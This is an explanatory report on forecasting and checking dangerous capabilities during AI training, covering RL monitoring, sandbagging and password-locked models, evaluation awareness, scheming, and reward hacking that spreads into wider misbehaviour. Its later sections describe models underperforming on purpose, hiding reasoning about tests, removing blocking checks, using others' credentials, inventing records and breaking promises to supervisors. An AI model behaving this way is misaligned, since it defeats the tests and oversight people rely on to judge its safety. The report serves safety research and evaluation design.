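- Jones and colleagues (2025) predicted rare harmful outputs, including help with making dangerous chemicals. They measured how likely a model was to give such an output to each of a small sample of queries. From the highest of these probabilities, they estimated the worst case among up to 1,000 times as many queries. This is a forecast about a dangerous behaviour, but for a model that already exists. It would not show what the model could do after more training.
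- Abahana and colleagues (2026) used successive checkpoints from training on human feedback to predict reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well while its work gets worse. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, their method ranked them correctly about 82 percent of the time. That is useful for deciding what to inspect, but too unreliable to clear a model by itself. It also predicts a fault in training rather than a new ability.
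- Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) repeated training runs with different random starting points. Abilities generally appeared at similar stages, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn from an earlier run. Some runs differed substantially from the rest, however.

A 2023 study by Biderman and colleagues is closer to what a developer needs. They tried to predict whether a finished model would memorise particular passages from its training data, using smaller models and its own partly trained checkpoints. They argued that such a forecast should above all avoid misses. A miss means training a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm only means discarding a trial run that used little compute.

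The same reasoning applies to dangerous capabilities, although false alarms are more expensive there. A false alarm at a checkpoint two months into a frontier run forces the developer to halt a costly project. The developer will be tempted to tune the forecast to produce fewer false alarms, which would make it miss more dangerous capabilities.

None of these studies predicted in advance that a model in training would acquire a dangerous capability. Barez and colleagues describe this kind of forecasting as underdeveloped. Developers may have better private forecasts, since Anthropic's 2023 policy called for an internal forecast before each training run. Outsiders can't judge those forecasts without seeing both the predictions and the results.

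### Can an ability appear between two checks?

SaferAI, which works on managing AI risks, raised this criticism in its comments on OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework. It cited the work on induction heads as evidence that learning from context had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in computation. A dangerous ability might therefore emerge over a threefold increase or less, which would make Anthropic's fourfold interval unsafe, so SaferAI preferred OpenAI's doubling rule.

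The evidence may be worse for both companies than SaferAI suggested. For a model of fixed size, going from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens only doubles the computation. A developer that tested at every doubling could have tested just before the change began and not again until just after it ended.

How fast such a change would be in a frontier run depends on whether it takes a fixed number of tokens or takes longer the more training has already been done. If an ability always took 2.5 billion tokens to form, it would take a ten-thousandth of a run as long as Nvidia's 25 trillion tokens, or about 17 minutes if the run lasted 120 days. If the amount of training had to double while an ability formed, an ability completed on the last day would have begun to form 60 days earlier. Induction heads form early in training, so we can't tell from them which case is closer to the truth for later, more complex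 abilities.

The best reply to SaferAI is that developers can test more often and with more specific measures. Olsson and colleagues detected the change because they saved dozens of checkpoints of each model and used a measure designed for that one skill. A developer could run quick automated tests of this kind on every checkpoint and keep the slow tests for checkpoints with unusual results. By testing the individual steps of an attack, it might see that an attack was becoming feasible several checkpoints before the model completed one.

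Researchers have sometimes found even earlier signs inside a model. Barez and colleagues describe work on grokking in which the mechanism for solving arithmetic problems grew steadily while the test score stayed flat. In language models, mechanisms for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before factual knowledge improved. In some small experiments, many components changed gradually and only their combined effect was abrupt. If dangerous abilities develop in the same way, a developer could anticipate them by examining the model's internals.

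It is hard to know what to look for in early checkpoints. In nearly all of these studies, researchers analyzed a model that already had the ability, found the mechanism, and traced it back through older checkpoints. A developer watching for a new dangerous capability doesn't yet have a model with that capability to analyze. Finer measurement also doesn't guarantee a smooth curve. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) used continuous measures of the models' internals to avoid false jumps and still found abrupt changes.

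A developer could start to learn how well early checkpoints predict later abilities by studying abilities that its last model already has. It could look for early signs of, say, hacking skill in that model's stored checkpoints, write down what they imply for the next run, and compare the prediction with the result. After several runs, it would know how often its forecasts were right and how large the errors were. Until then, it should use forecasts only to add tests or run them sooner, because a forecast that an ability is far off is too uncertain to justify skipping a test.

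## How can a model be checked during reinforcement learning?

During reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes thousands of scored attempts at every training step, so a developer can watch an ability grow without running a separate test. But the records cover only the training tasks, and they reflect what the model usually does rather than the most it could do. The developer still has to test a copy of a checkpoint to find out whether it is dangerous. A little RL can turn a rare success into a reliable skill, so the amount of computation used is a poor guide to when to test.

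### What happens in an RL run

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent to answer questions with a search tool. A typical question is about the nationality of a film's director. The agent writes a thought, sends a search query and reads the paragraphs that come back. It finds the director's name there and uses it in a second query. It answers after at most five rounds, and a program scores the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

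The model tries each question eight times, and the training process compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. The process then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. The cycle repeats with the updated model and more questions. Zhai and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps.

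If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) drop such groups in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. With all-or-nothing rewards, a model must succeed at a task occasionally before RL can make it better at that task. The first success on a task the model had always failed is therefore an early warning, and it appears in the training records.

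### What the records show

During pretraining, a developer mainly learns how well the model predicts text. An RL run also produces a record of each attempt at a task, including the model's written reasoning, its commands, the results and the reward. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave their models 512 problems per training step and 16 tries at each. That is 8,192 attempts per step and over 1.6 million in 200 steps, more than most tests of dangerous abilities could include.

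The attempts can also show which parts of a skill the model has learned. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They drew each solution as a tree of smaller calculations and tracked the success rate for each tree shape. The models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. A developer could track a model's success at each step of a cyberattack in the same way.

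The average reward is harder to interpret. Khatri and colleagues remove a problem once the model solves it at least 90 percent of the time, so the remaining problems get harder and the average can stay flat while the model improves. For a steady measure, they test the model every 100 steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training. Even those scores can mislead, because in runs with small batches they kept rising after progress on other benchmarks had stalled.

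Progress on the training tasks may also be a poor predictor of changes in other abilities. Cheng and colleagues trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, on the same maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

Frequent testing on a small set of tasks gives very noisy results. For example, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports tests of coding agents after 10, 15 and 20 steps of RL. On a set of 89 command-line tasks, the share that one agent solved within eight attempts fell from 46.1 to 39.3 percent. The drop was only six tasks in a single run, so it could easily be chance.

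### Why computation is a poor clock

DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) on RL for its reasoning model R1-Zero, according to Khatri and colleagues. This was 3.75 percent of the computation used for pretraining. A rule that requires a test whenever total training computation quadruples would not have required one during that run.

The same rule would miss a large increase in RL. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL computation for its o3 model as for o1. If DeepSeek had multiplied R1-Zero's RL by ten, the model's total training computation would have grown by only about a third.

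How much an ability improves depends heavily on which tasks the developer trains on. *OMEGA* (2025) describes RL on separate maths skills. In one setting, the model initially solved 13 percent of polygon-rotation problems and gained nearly 70 percentage points. On pattern matching, it went from 6 to 22 percent. The developer chooses the training tasks, so the task list is useful evidence of which abilities may improve. A company that adds hacking exercises to a run should expect the model to get better at hacking, and should test for that even if the exercises use little computation.

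### Do the gains follow a predictable curve?

A developer could ignore pretraining and count only the computation spent on RL. Khatri and colleagues found that the share of problems solved, *R*, then follows an S-shaped curve:

*R = R₀ + (M − R₀) ÷ (1 + (H ÷ C)^B)*

Here *C* is the RL computation so far, *R₀* is the starting score and *M* is the ceiling. *H* is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

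In one of their comparisons, *B* was about 2 for their preferred method. At that value, the model has made 20 percent of its total gain when *C* is half of *H*, and 80 percent when *C* is twice *H*. If a developer tested at every fourfold increase in RL computation, 60 percent of the total gain could occur between two tests. Testing at every doubling would reduce this to a third of the total gain.

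The curve also lets a developer forecast the rest of a run. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. When they repeated a run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about two percentage points.

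These results are good, but they cover a narrow case. The researchers predicted scores on maths problems like those in training, plus some coding, and left RL for agents to future work. They also had to exclude roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours to get stable fits, so the method is of little use for predicting the start of a run. Like the pretraining curves, each curve applies to only one training recipe. For example, storing the numbers in one part of the model with greater precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent.

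Cheng and colleagues tested forecasts on a wider range of tasks. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs and continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. The predictions were reliable for maths and for the average score, but much less so for coding and planning. Cyberattack skills are therefore likely to be hard to forecast, since an attack involves a lot of coding and planning.

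They also compared the S-shaped curve with one with no ceiling. During the first 200 steps, the two often fitted almost equally well. After that, one run stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the other run levelled off. A developer may therefore be unable to tell from early results whether the model is about to stop improving.

### Checkpoints that don't form a line

Testing at intervals works best if each checkpoint develops from the one before, but many finished models have a more complicated history. DeepCoder-14B, an open coding model, began as a Qwen model. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on reasoning written by its stronger model R1, and DeepCoder's developers then trained the result further with RL. Someone who tested only the checkpoints from the last stage would have missed whatever the model learned from R1.

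Training one model on another's answers, called distillation, can transfer abilities quickly. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a small Qwen maths model with a version distilled from R1. The distilled version solved clearly more problems, however many attempts the researchers allowed. A model can therefore pass every earlier test and then acquire a dangerous ability through distillation.

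Developers can also split a run into branches. They might train one copy of a checkpoint on coding and another on science, then average the weights or distill both into a single model. Tests of the two copies would not show what the combined model can do.

RL doesn't have to start from the newest checkpoint. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which checkpoints that scored higher after fine-tuning did not reliably become better models after RL. As with fine-tuning, checkpoints with too much earlier training sometimes gained less from RL, and their answers were less varied. So a developer may go back to an older checkpoint that looked weaker in its tests.

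A developer can record which weights and which models' answers went into each checkpoint. It should test again whenever it merges branches or uses a new teacher model, starting with the teacher's dangerous abilities.

### Does RL create new abilities?

If RL only brings out abilities that the model already has, a thorough test before RL could show how far the model might go. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using a measure called pass@k. It is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

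*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a pass@1 of 0.5 percent but a pass@256 of 72 percent. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves the problem, while pass@k with a large *k* measures whether it can solve the problem at all. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

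Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL on maths, coding and visual problems. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent more of the problems with 128 attempts each. In another experiment, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during RL, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The researchers concluded that RL had made the models more reliable but reduced the range of problems they could solve.

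Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems that it had answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Their evidence that RL added no new ways of reasoning is weaker, because part of it comes from comparing answers to only two problems. They also left open whether much longer RL would change the outcome.

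*ProRL*, also from 2025, suggested that it would. According to Khatri and colleagues, the study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks. The trained model found solution strategies beyond those of the original model.

Later experiments found both effects. Cheng and colleagues often saw pass@1 rise and pass@1024 fall, especially in maths. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that their Qwen model rarely solved, RL on maths alone raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found the largest gains when pretraining had included a limited number of difficult examples. RL then added more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems harder than any in pretraining. RL added little when pretraining had covered the material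 well. *OMEGA* found scores near zero after RL in most settings where the problems needed a new strategy.

Agents might gain more from RL, because they can use the result of one action to choose the next. Zhai and colleagues gave their agent 100 questions that each required two searches, the second depending on the first. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 and the RL version solved 81. The RL version solved five questions that the original had missed and missed one that the original had solved. If each of those six changes had been a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen 22 percent of the time, so the result only weakly supports the paper's claim that RL taught the agent something new.

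Part of the disagreement comes from how many attempts researchers allow a model before they call an ability absent. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 53 percent chance of failing all 64 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also showed mathematically that RL can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves just by changing how often it uses strategies it already has. Pass@k rises if RL makes a rare but valid strategy more common, and falls if RL favours a strategy that fails on those problems.

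For safety, whether a test could have found the ability matters more than whether the model already had it. Almost no practical test can distinguish a model that completes an attack once in 10,000 tries from one that never does.

### What can a check before RL rule out?

If Yue and colleagues are right, a developer could measure pass@k before RL and treat it as a rough ceiling on the score afterward. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that checkpoints from the middle of pretraining with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it. But applying RL directly to a checkpoint also raised pass@32 on school maths, so the earlier score was not a strict limit.

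*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how such a test can fail. Qu separately taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models were then tested on 150 problems that combined two to four operations. None of them solved any problem in 64 attempts each. After identical RL, two still solved none, but the third solved 48 percent on the first try.

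The reason for the difference was in the training records. Before RL, the third model could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. At that rate, a test of 150 problems has a 64 percent chance of including none that the model can solve.

A reinforcement learning run includes so many attempts that it can reward successes too rare for the test to find. Qu's test made 9,600 attempts per model. If those attempts were independent and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be about 3 in 9,600. At the 8,192 attempts per step that Cheng and colleagues used, the model would then have two or three successes to learn from per step, on average.

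Testing the parts of a task separately, which might seem a way around this, also gave the wrong answer in Qu's experiment.

| Training before RL | Model | Second operation alone | Combined problems before RL | Combined problems after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations separately | Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations separately | Gemma-3-1B | 100% | 0% | 48% |
| Both operations separately | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
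| First operation, then 300 combined examples | Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 0.3% | 17% |
| First operation, then 300 combined examples | Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0.1% | 23% |
| First operation, then 300 combined examples | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1% | 0.5% | 40% |

The last two columns give success on the first try. Two models that had mastered both operations never learned to combine them. Three models that almost always failed the second operation on its own learned to solve many combined problems, apparently because they could use it only as part of a longer solution. The models were tiny and the task was artificial, so the percentages would not carry over to a frontier model. Still, the experiment shows that testing each operation separately can mislead in either direction about whether RL will teach a model to combine them.

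An earlier RL run may be a better guide. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined which problems a model gets better at during post-training. The best prediction from the model before post-training had a correlation of 0.36 with the actual gains for one model and 0.17 for another, which accounts for about 13 and 3 percent of the variation. A checkpoint from a different post-training run predicted the gains better, but in the more careful comparison its correlations were still only 0.37 and 0.28, against 0.28 and 0.16 for the model before post-training. These correlations are strong enough to help choose which tests to run first, but far too weak to show that a new run is safe.

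A developer can get more direct evidence by running a short RL trial before the main run and testing the resulting model. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned RL run on hold and used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. A trial can reveal abilities that RL brings out quickly, but abilities that take longer to develop could still appear in the full run.

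### Watching the run and testing the checkpoint

OpenAI reports in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) that it also tracks signs of misalignment across RL training steps. It uses these signs to investigate how training contributes to bad behaviour and to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It does not say how many warnings would lead to a pause.

Continuous monitoring is well suited to rare misbehaviour. If a model did something harmful once in 100,000 attempts, a run with 8,192 attempts per step would produce an example about every 12 steps. A test with a few hundred attempts would probably miss it. But OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, it also prevents observers from seeing what the model would have done next.

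OpenAI also searches more actively, using AI agents as auditors. They change a task or its setting, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost data. OpenAI then turns these findings into fixed tests that it can repeat on other models.

These checks mainly measure how a model tends to behave. A model could become much better at finding security flaws while following every instruction, and the monitors would flag nothing. Anyone who stole its weights would still have the improved skill. Measuring that skill requires a capability test with full elicitation on a copy of the checkpoint.

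A checkpoint from the middle of an RL run needs less preparation for testing than a raw pretraining checkpoint, because it can already follow instructions and use tools. But the model may get better at recognising tests as RL continues, and an agent with network access could cause harm before the testers finish. Yue and colleagues' results give another reason to test older checkpoints as well as the newest.

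The training records can help decide when to run these slower tests. A developer could start one when:

- the model first succeeds at a risky kind of task that it had always failed;
- its scores rise above the forecast curve;
- the developer adds a new kind of training task;
- two branches join, or the model learns from a new teacher.

The first two triggers work only if the training tasks resemble the dangerous ones. A company that trains on maths alone will see no rewards for hacking, even if the model gets better at hacking as a side effect. To cover that case, it could run a fixed set of automated hacking tasks on a saved checkpoint every 100 steps, as Khatri and colleagues did with maths problems, and keep those tasks out of training.

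## Can a model hide an ability or an aim from a check during training?

Researchers have trained models to hide abilities from tests, and testers have usually recovered those abilities by fine-tuning the model on a few correct answers. Hidden aims are harder to find. A model in training may reveal one by writing about how to please its grader, but later training can remove that writing without removing the aim. A low score after fine-tuning is therefore better evidence that a model lacks an ability than good behaviour at a checkpoint is that it lacks a hidden aim.

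### Ability and tendency

A model's tendencies don't always match its abilities. It may be able to falsify a log but never do it, or it may attempt it often but do it badly.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does well on typical requests, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do well. For a translation task, asking the model to imitate a professional translator would be reasonable, but pasting in a dictionary would not. An ability the model possesses can be hidden from testers who don't know the right prompt. This makes it hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because the right prompt may be one nobody has tried.

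A checkpoint that completes an attack in a test is able to carry one out, but good behaviour in a test shows only how the checkpoint behaves in those situations at that point in training. RL can change that behaviour a good deal. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after RL for reasoning. After RL, the models exploited flaws in their tasks 32 to 170 percent more often.

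Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, is a tendency that spoils tests of ability.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities in models so that they would know what a good test should find. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate one with 1 billion. They then fine-tuned the password-locked model without using the password and measured how much of its performance came back.

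One way to express the result is as a share of the hidden gap:

*share recovered = (F − L) ÷ (P − L)*

*L* is the locked model's score without the password, *P* is its score with the password, and *F* is its score after fine-tuning. If *L* were 20, *P* were 60 and *F* were 58, fine-tuning would have recovered 95 percent of the gap between *L* and *P*, and the test would still understate the model's ability by 2 points.

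On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Examples from one subject usually restored performance in others too, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. However, fine-tuning on reference explanations of faults in code never fully restored the model's ability to explain them.

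Fine-tuning needed good examples, and it recovered only part of the ability when they came from a weaker model. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude model. The problem would be worse for an ability beyond that of human experts, because nobody could write a correct example.

Testers who can recognise a right answer but cannot produce one can use RL instead. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining faults. It worked less well in maths, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that there was rarely a correct solution to reward. When the researchers locked a model to produce random text, RL recovered nothing.

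All of these models had learned the task before they acquired the lock. The researchers also trained tiny models from scratch on a puzzle with the lock in place, to see whether an ability hidden from the start would be harder to recover. Recovery took two to four times as many examples, but the number was still small.

The main weakness of the evidence is that a password is a simple rule. A model that underperformed for its own reasons might do so based on many features of the situation. It might also avoid the right answer so consistently that RL would have no correct answers to reward.

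Fine-tuning is still the most widely used way to recover hidden abilities, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes an alternative that sets a few of the model's internal values to match those in an honest reference. In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94 to 101 percent of the lost performance. An adjustment worked out on school science questions also brought out hidden hazardous knowledge, so testers may not need examples of the dangerous task itself. But the internal signal differed depending on whether a prompt, fine-tuning or RL had caused the sandbagging, so a tester who did not know the cause might look for the wrong signal.

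### Recognising a model that sandbags

Working out which models are sandbagging is harder than making them perform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams, with researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. One team prepared two models that underperformed on some tests and three honest models with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The other team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and measuring signals inside the models.

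The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged the three models that weren't sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still had only two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

Training on just one correct example of the test task brought both sandbaggers up to full performance. But it also improved some honest models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training on tasks where the sandbaggers had performed honestly did not help, which agrees with what Greenblatt and colleagues found for subjects outside the lock.

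To decide whether to stop a run, a developer can fine-tune a copy of every checkpoint on correct examples and compare the higher score with the alarm level. For this decision, it doesn't need to know whether the original score was low because of sandbagging or ordinary under-elicitation. The cause matters for other decisions, because if a model has deliberately hidden one ability, its good behaviour in other tests deserves less trust.

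This approach has been shown to work only on questions with clear answers. Taylor and colleagues did not test it on open-ended tasks, such as a long cyberattack. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that choose to underperform.

Testers can also look for a tendency to sandbag even if they don't know what the model can really do. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets data-analysis questions either on their own or with a note about a fictional assessment of dangerous capabilities. According to the note, models that score too high will undergo training that significantly reduces their abilities. If a model does worse with the note, that shows it might sandbag, but not that it has done so on any real test.

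### Does the model recognise the test?

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that a model became more aware of being tested during part of the RL for o3, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The figures come from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. None of the training tasks were alignment tests, so the model was not just recognising a kind of task it had trained on.

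The count of such remarks stayed at zero on capability tests throughout. That is encouraging for checks of dangerous capabilities, but those tests were hard engineering tasks, and questions about bioweapons would look much more like a safety test. The count also covers only what the model wrote down. A broader measure, including any reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the model, rose on both capability and alignment tests. OpenAI saw the same rise in more recent RL runs.

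Falling rates can be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI compared the o3 checkpoint from the end of this RL with the released model on several tests. These are the results for three of them.

| Test | Wrote about scoring or oversight, end of RL | Same, released model | Misbehaved, end of RL | Same, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz where a high score would block the model's deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
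| Log with readings above the permitted limit | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |

On the quiz, the released model misbehaved by underperforming on purpose about six times as often as the checkpoint, even though it had since been through safety training. On the log test, both the misbehaviour and the reasoning about oversight almost disappeared. OpenAI does not know whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down what it thought about the test.

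Newer models raise the same doubt. Apollo Research reports that GPT-5.6 mentioned being tested less often than GPT-5.5 did on one of its sets of tests. It suggests that GPT-5.6 may recognise these tests so easily that it doesn't need to reason about them in writing. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found that a model can behave differently depending on oversight without mentioning tests in its written reasoning. Such a model mentioned them in 0 to 1 percent of episodes, compared with 6 to 23 percent for the original model.

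Researchers can instead look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal in six open models that separated benchmark questions from real users' messages. Given one of each, the signal identified the benchmark question more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It barely helped predict which answers would mention a test.

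The researchers measured the signal at each stage of training in the Olmo 3 models, whose checkpoints are public. The signal was already present at the end of pretraining and grew stronger when the models learned to follow instructions. In the larger model, the share of answers with any written hint of awareness rose from 0.9 percent after pretraining to 6.1 percent in the final reasoning version.

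A developer that wants to test a model before it can recognise a test may therefore have to start before pretraining ends. The evidence for such early recognition is modest, because benchmark questions differ from ordinary messages in topic and style, and the signal could reflect those differences even if the model does not recognise a test. Heidari and colleagues also did not show that the signal made these models underperform.

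### Why assess the whole training run?

Apollo Research argues that outside experts should examine all of post-training, as well as the finished model. It is mainly concerned with scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while concealing intentions or abilities from the developer. It proposes looking for scheming during training because a scheming model may be easier to catch early.

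The argument assumes that scheming would develop during training. Apollo Research thinks a model is unlikely to first start scheming while in use, because it would need both a stable goal and a good sense of when it was being watched. It thinks scheming is most likely to come from RL on long tasks. If a model with the wrong goal gets a higher reward by pretending to have the right one, training will reinforce the pretence.

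At first the model would not be good at hiding an aim. It would have to work through the strategy in its written reasoning, where testers could read it, and it would sometimes misbehave when someone was watching. With more training, it would make fewer such mistakes. Its reasoning would also reveal less, because developers often penalise long answers and the model would no longer need to spell out a familiar strategy. Training it to sound helpful and harmless could have a similar effect. So the finished model might show much weaker evidence of the same aim.

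The proposal puts the chance that scheming is detectable during post-training but much harder to detect at the end at just over 50 percent, though its author is "very uncertain". If scheming is never detectable, tests during training don't help, and if it stays easy to detect, a test at the end is enough. Each part of the claim has to be more likely than the whole. If the two were independent and each had a 75 percent chance of being true, both would be true 56 percent of the time. The author is less confident that written evidence fades than that behaviour changes, and doubts that a model's own sandbagging would be easier to find partway through a run.

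The proposal has three levels of access for outsiders:

- In checkpoint evaluations, outsiders test saved copies from the run. They can send the developer a fixed set of tests to carry out, or work with the checkpoints directly, which lets them follow up on surprising results. Either way they need to see the model's unedited reasoning.
- In data inspections, they examine the fine-tuning examples, the RL tasks and rewards, and the records of the model's attempts. These can reveal whether training actually rewarded deception, which a test on separate tasks cannot. To limit the exposure of trade secrets, a first trial could cover an old run, or only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently.
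- In process reviews, the developer shares a record of what went wrong during the run and what it did in response.

Apollo Research plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading developers to accept them. But it gives a good reason for involving outsiders. A developer has little commercial incentive to look for a problem that users won't notice, and if it says it found nothing, others have no way to check.

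The proposal does less to answer the objection that testing comes too late. Apollo Research sees it as an advantage that assessments can run alongside training without delaying a release, and suggests that early ones need not be tied to the release schedule. Such an assessment could explain how a problem arose, but nobody could rely on it to stop a run in time unless the developer waited for the result before continuing training.

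### Reward hacking as a warning sign

There is some evidence that bad tendencies become visible partway through RL. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking in Anthropic's training environments. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and try to undermine oversight, although the tasks had only rewarded cheating at code.

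Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with an open model of 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose automatic tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail, and they hinted at ways to cheat. Each run lasted only 24 steps. They also looked for misbehaviour in unrelated situations, such as one in which the model could frame a colleague for breaking the rules. In runs where the model learned to cheat, its misbehaviour elsewhere began to rise at about the same time, but there was no such rise in the other runs.

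A developer that tracks cheating during RL would therefore have had a warning before these runs ended. The experiment made cheating unusually easy to learn, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in an ordinary run. During the o3 run, successful reward hacking remained very rare, and OpenAI found no sign of the broader misalignment that MacDiarmid and colleagues described.

The cheating model also became less misaligned when Jose and Stastny told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, and its scores were close to those of models that had never cheated. The amount of cheating is therefore not a reliable measure of how misaligned the model has become, so testers also have to measure its wider behaviour.

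### When the tendency comes after the ability

Apollo Research also argues that a very capable, misaligned model might escape during the test. If the model became misaligned before it became dangerous, an earlier check could have caught the problem while testing was still safe.

But a model may become dangerous first. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on code with security flaws. Training on such code can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, but only two of the models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, did this consistently. The researchers tested checkpoints throughout the fine-tuning and found that the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task before the wider misbehaviour appeared.

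The result is a good argument for checks during this kind of fine-tuning. In five of the seven cases where misbehaviour appeared, the developer could have stopped in time and kept at least 90 percent of the skill. The result is less encouraging for Apollo Research's argument about dangerous models, because the models learned the skill before they misbehaved. They had also finished their original training before the experiment began, so they already had their general abilities.

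Apollo Research's own account of scheming has the same difficulty. Apollo considers scheming unlikely to arise in pretraining and most likely to come from RL on long tasks. By then a model already has broad knowledge, and it may have had several earlier rounds of RL. A check could still catch scheming before the model gains a dangerous ability that also depends on this kind of RL, such as carrying out an attack over many days. The check would probably come too late for an ability the model had gained from scientific papers.

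A developer can't assume either order, so its protections have to match what the model can do, however well the model has behaved in tests.

### Good behaviour that doesn't last

A weak checkpoint may behave well because it has not yet learned to seek reward from the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this on checkpoints from the o3 run in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that would have let them finish a coding task.

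| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer that tested only the first situation would have concluded that RL had improved the model. The researchers considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints being better at absorbing the documents, and found that none of them accounted for the change. Across 14 coding tests that used style instead of honesty, the tendency to follow the grader's preference also grew on average, though the evidence on some tests was mixed.

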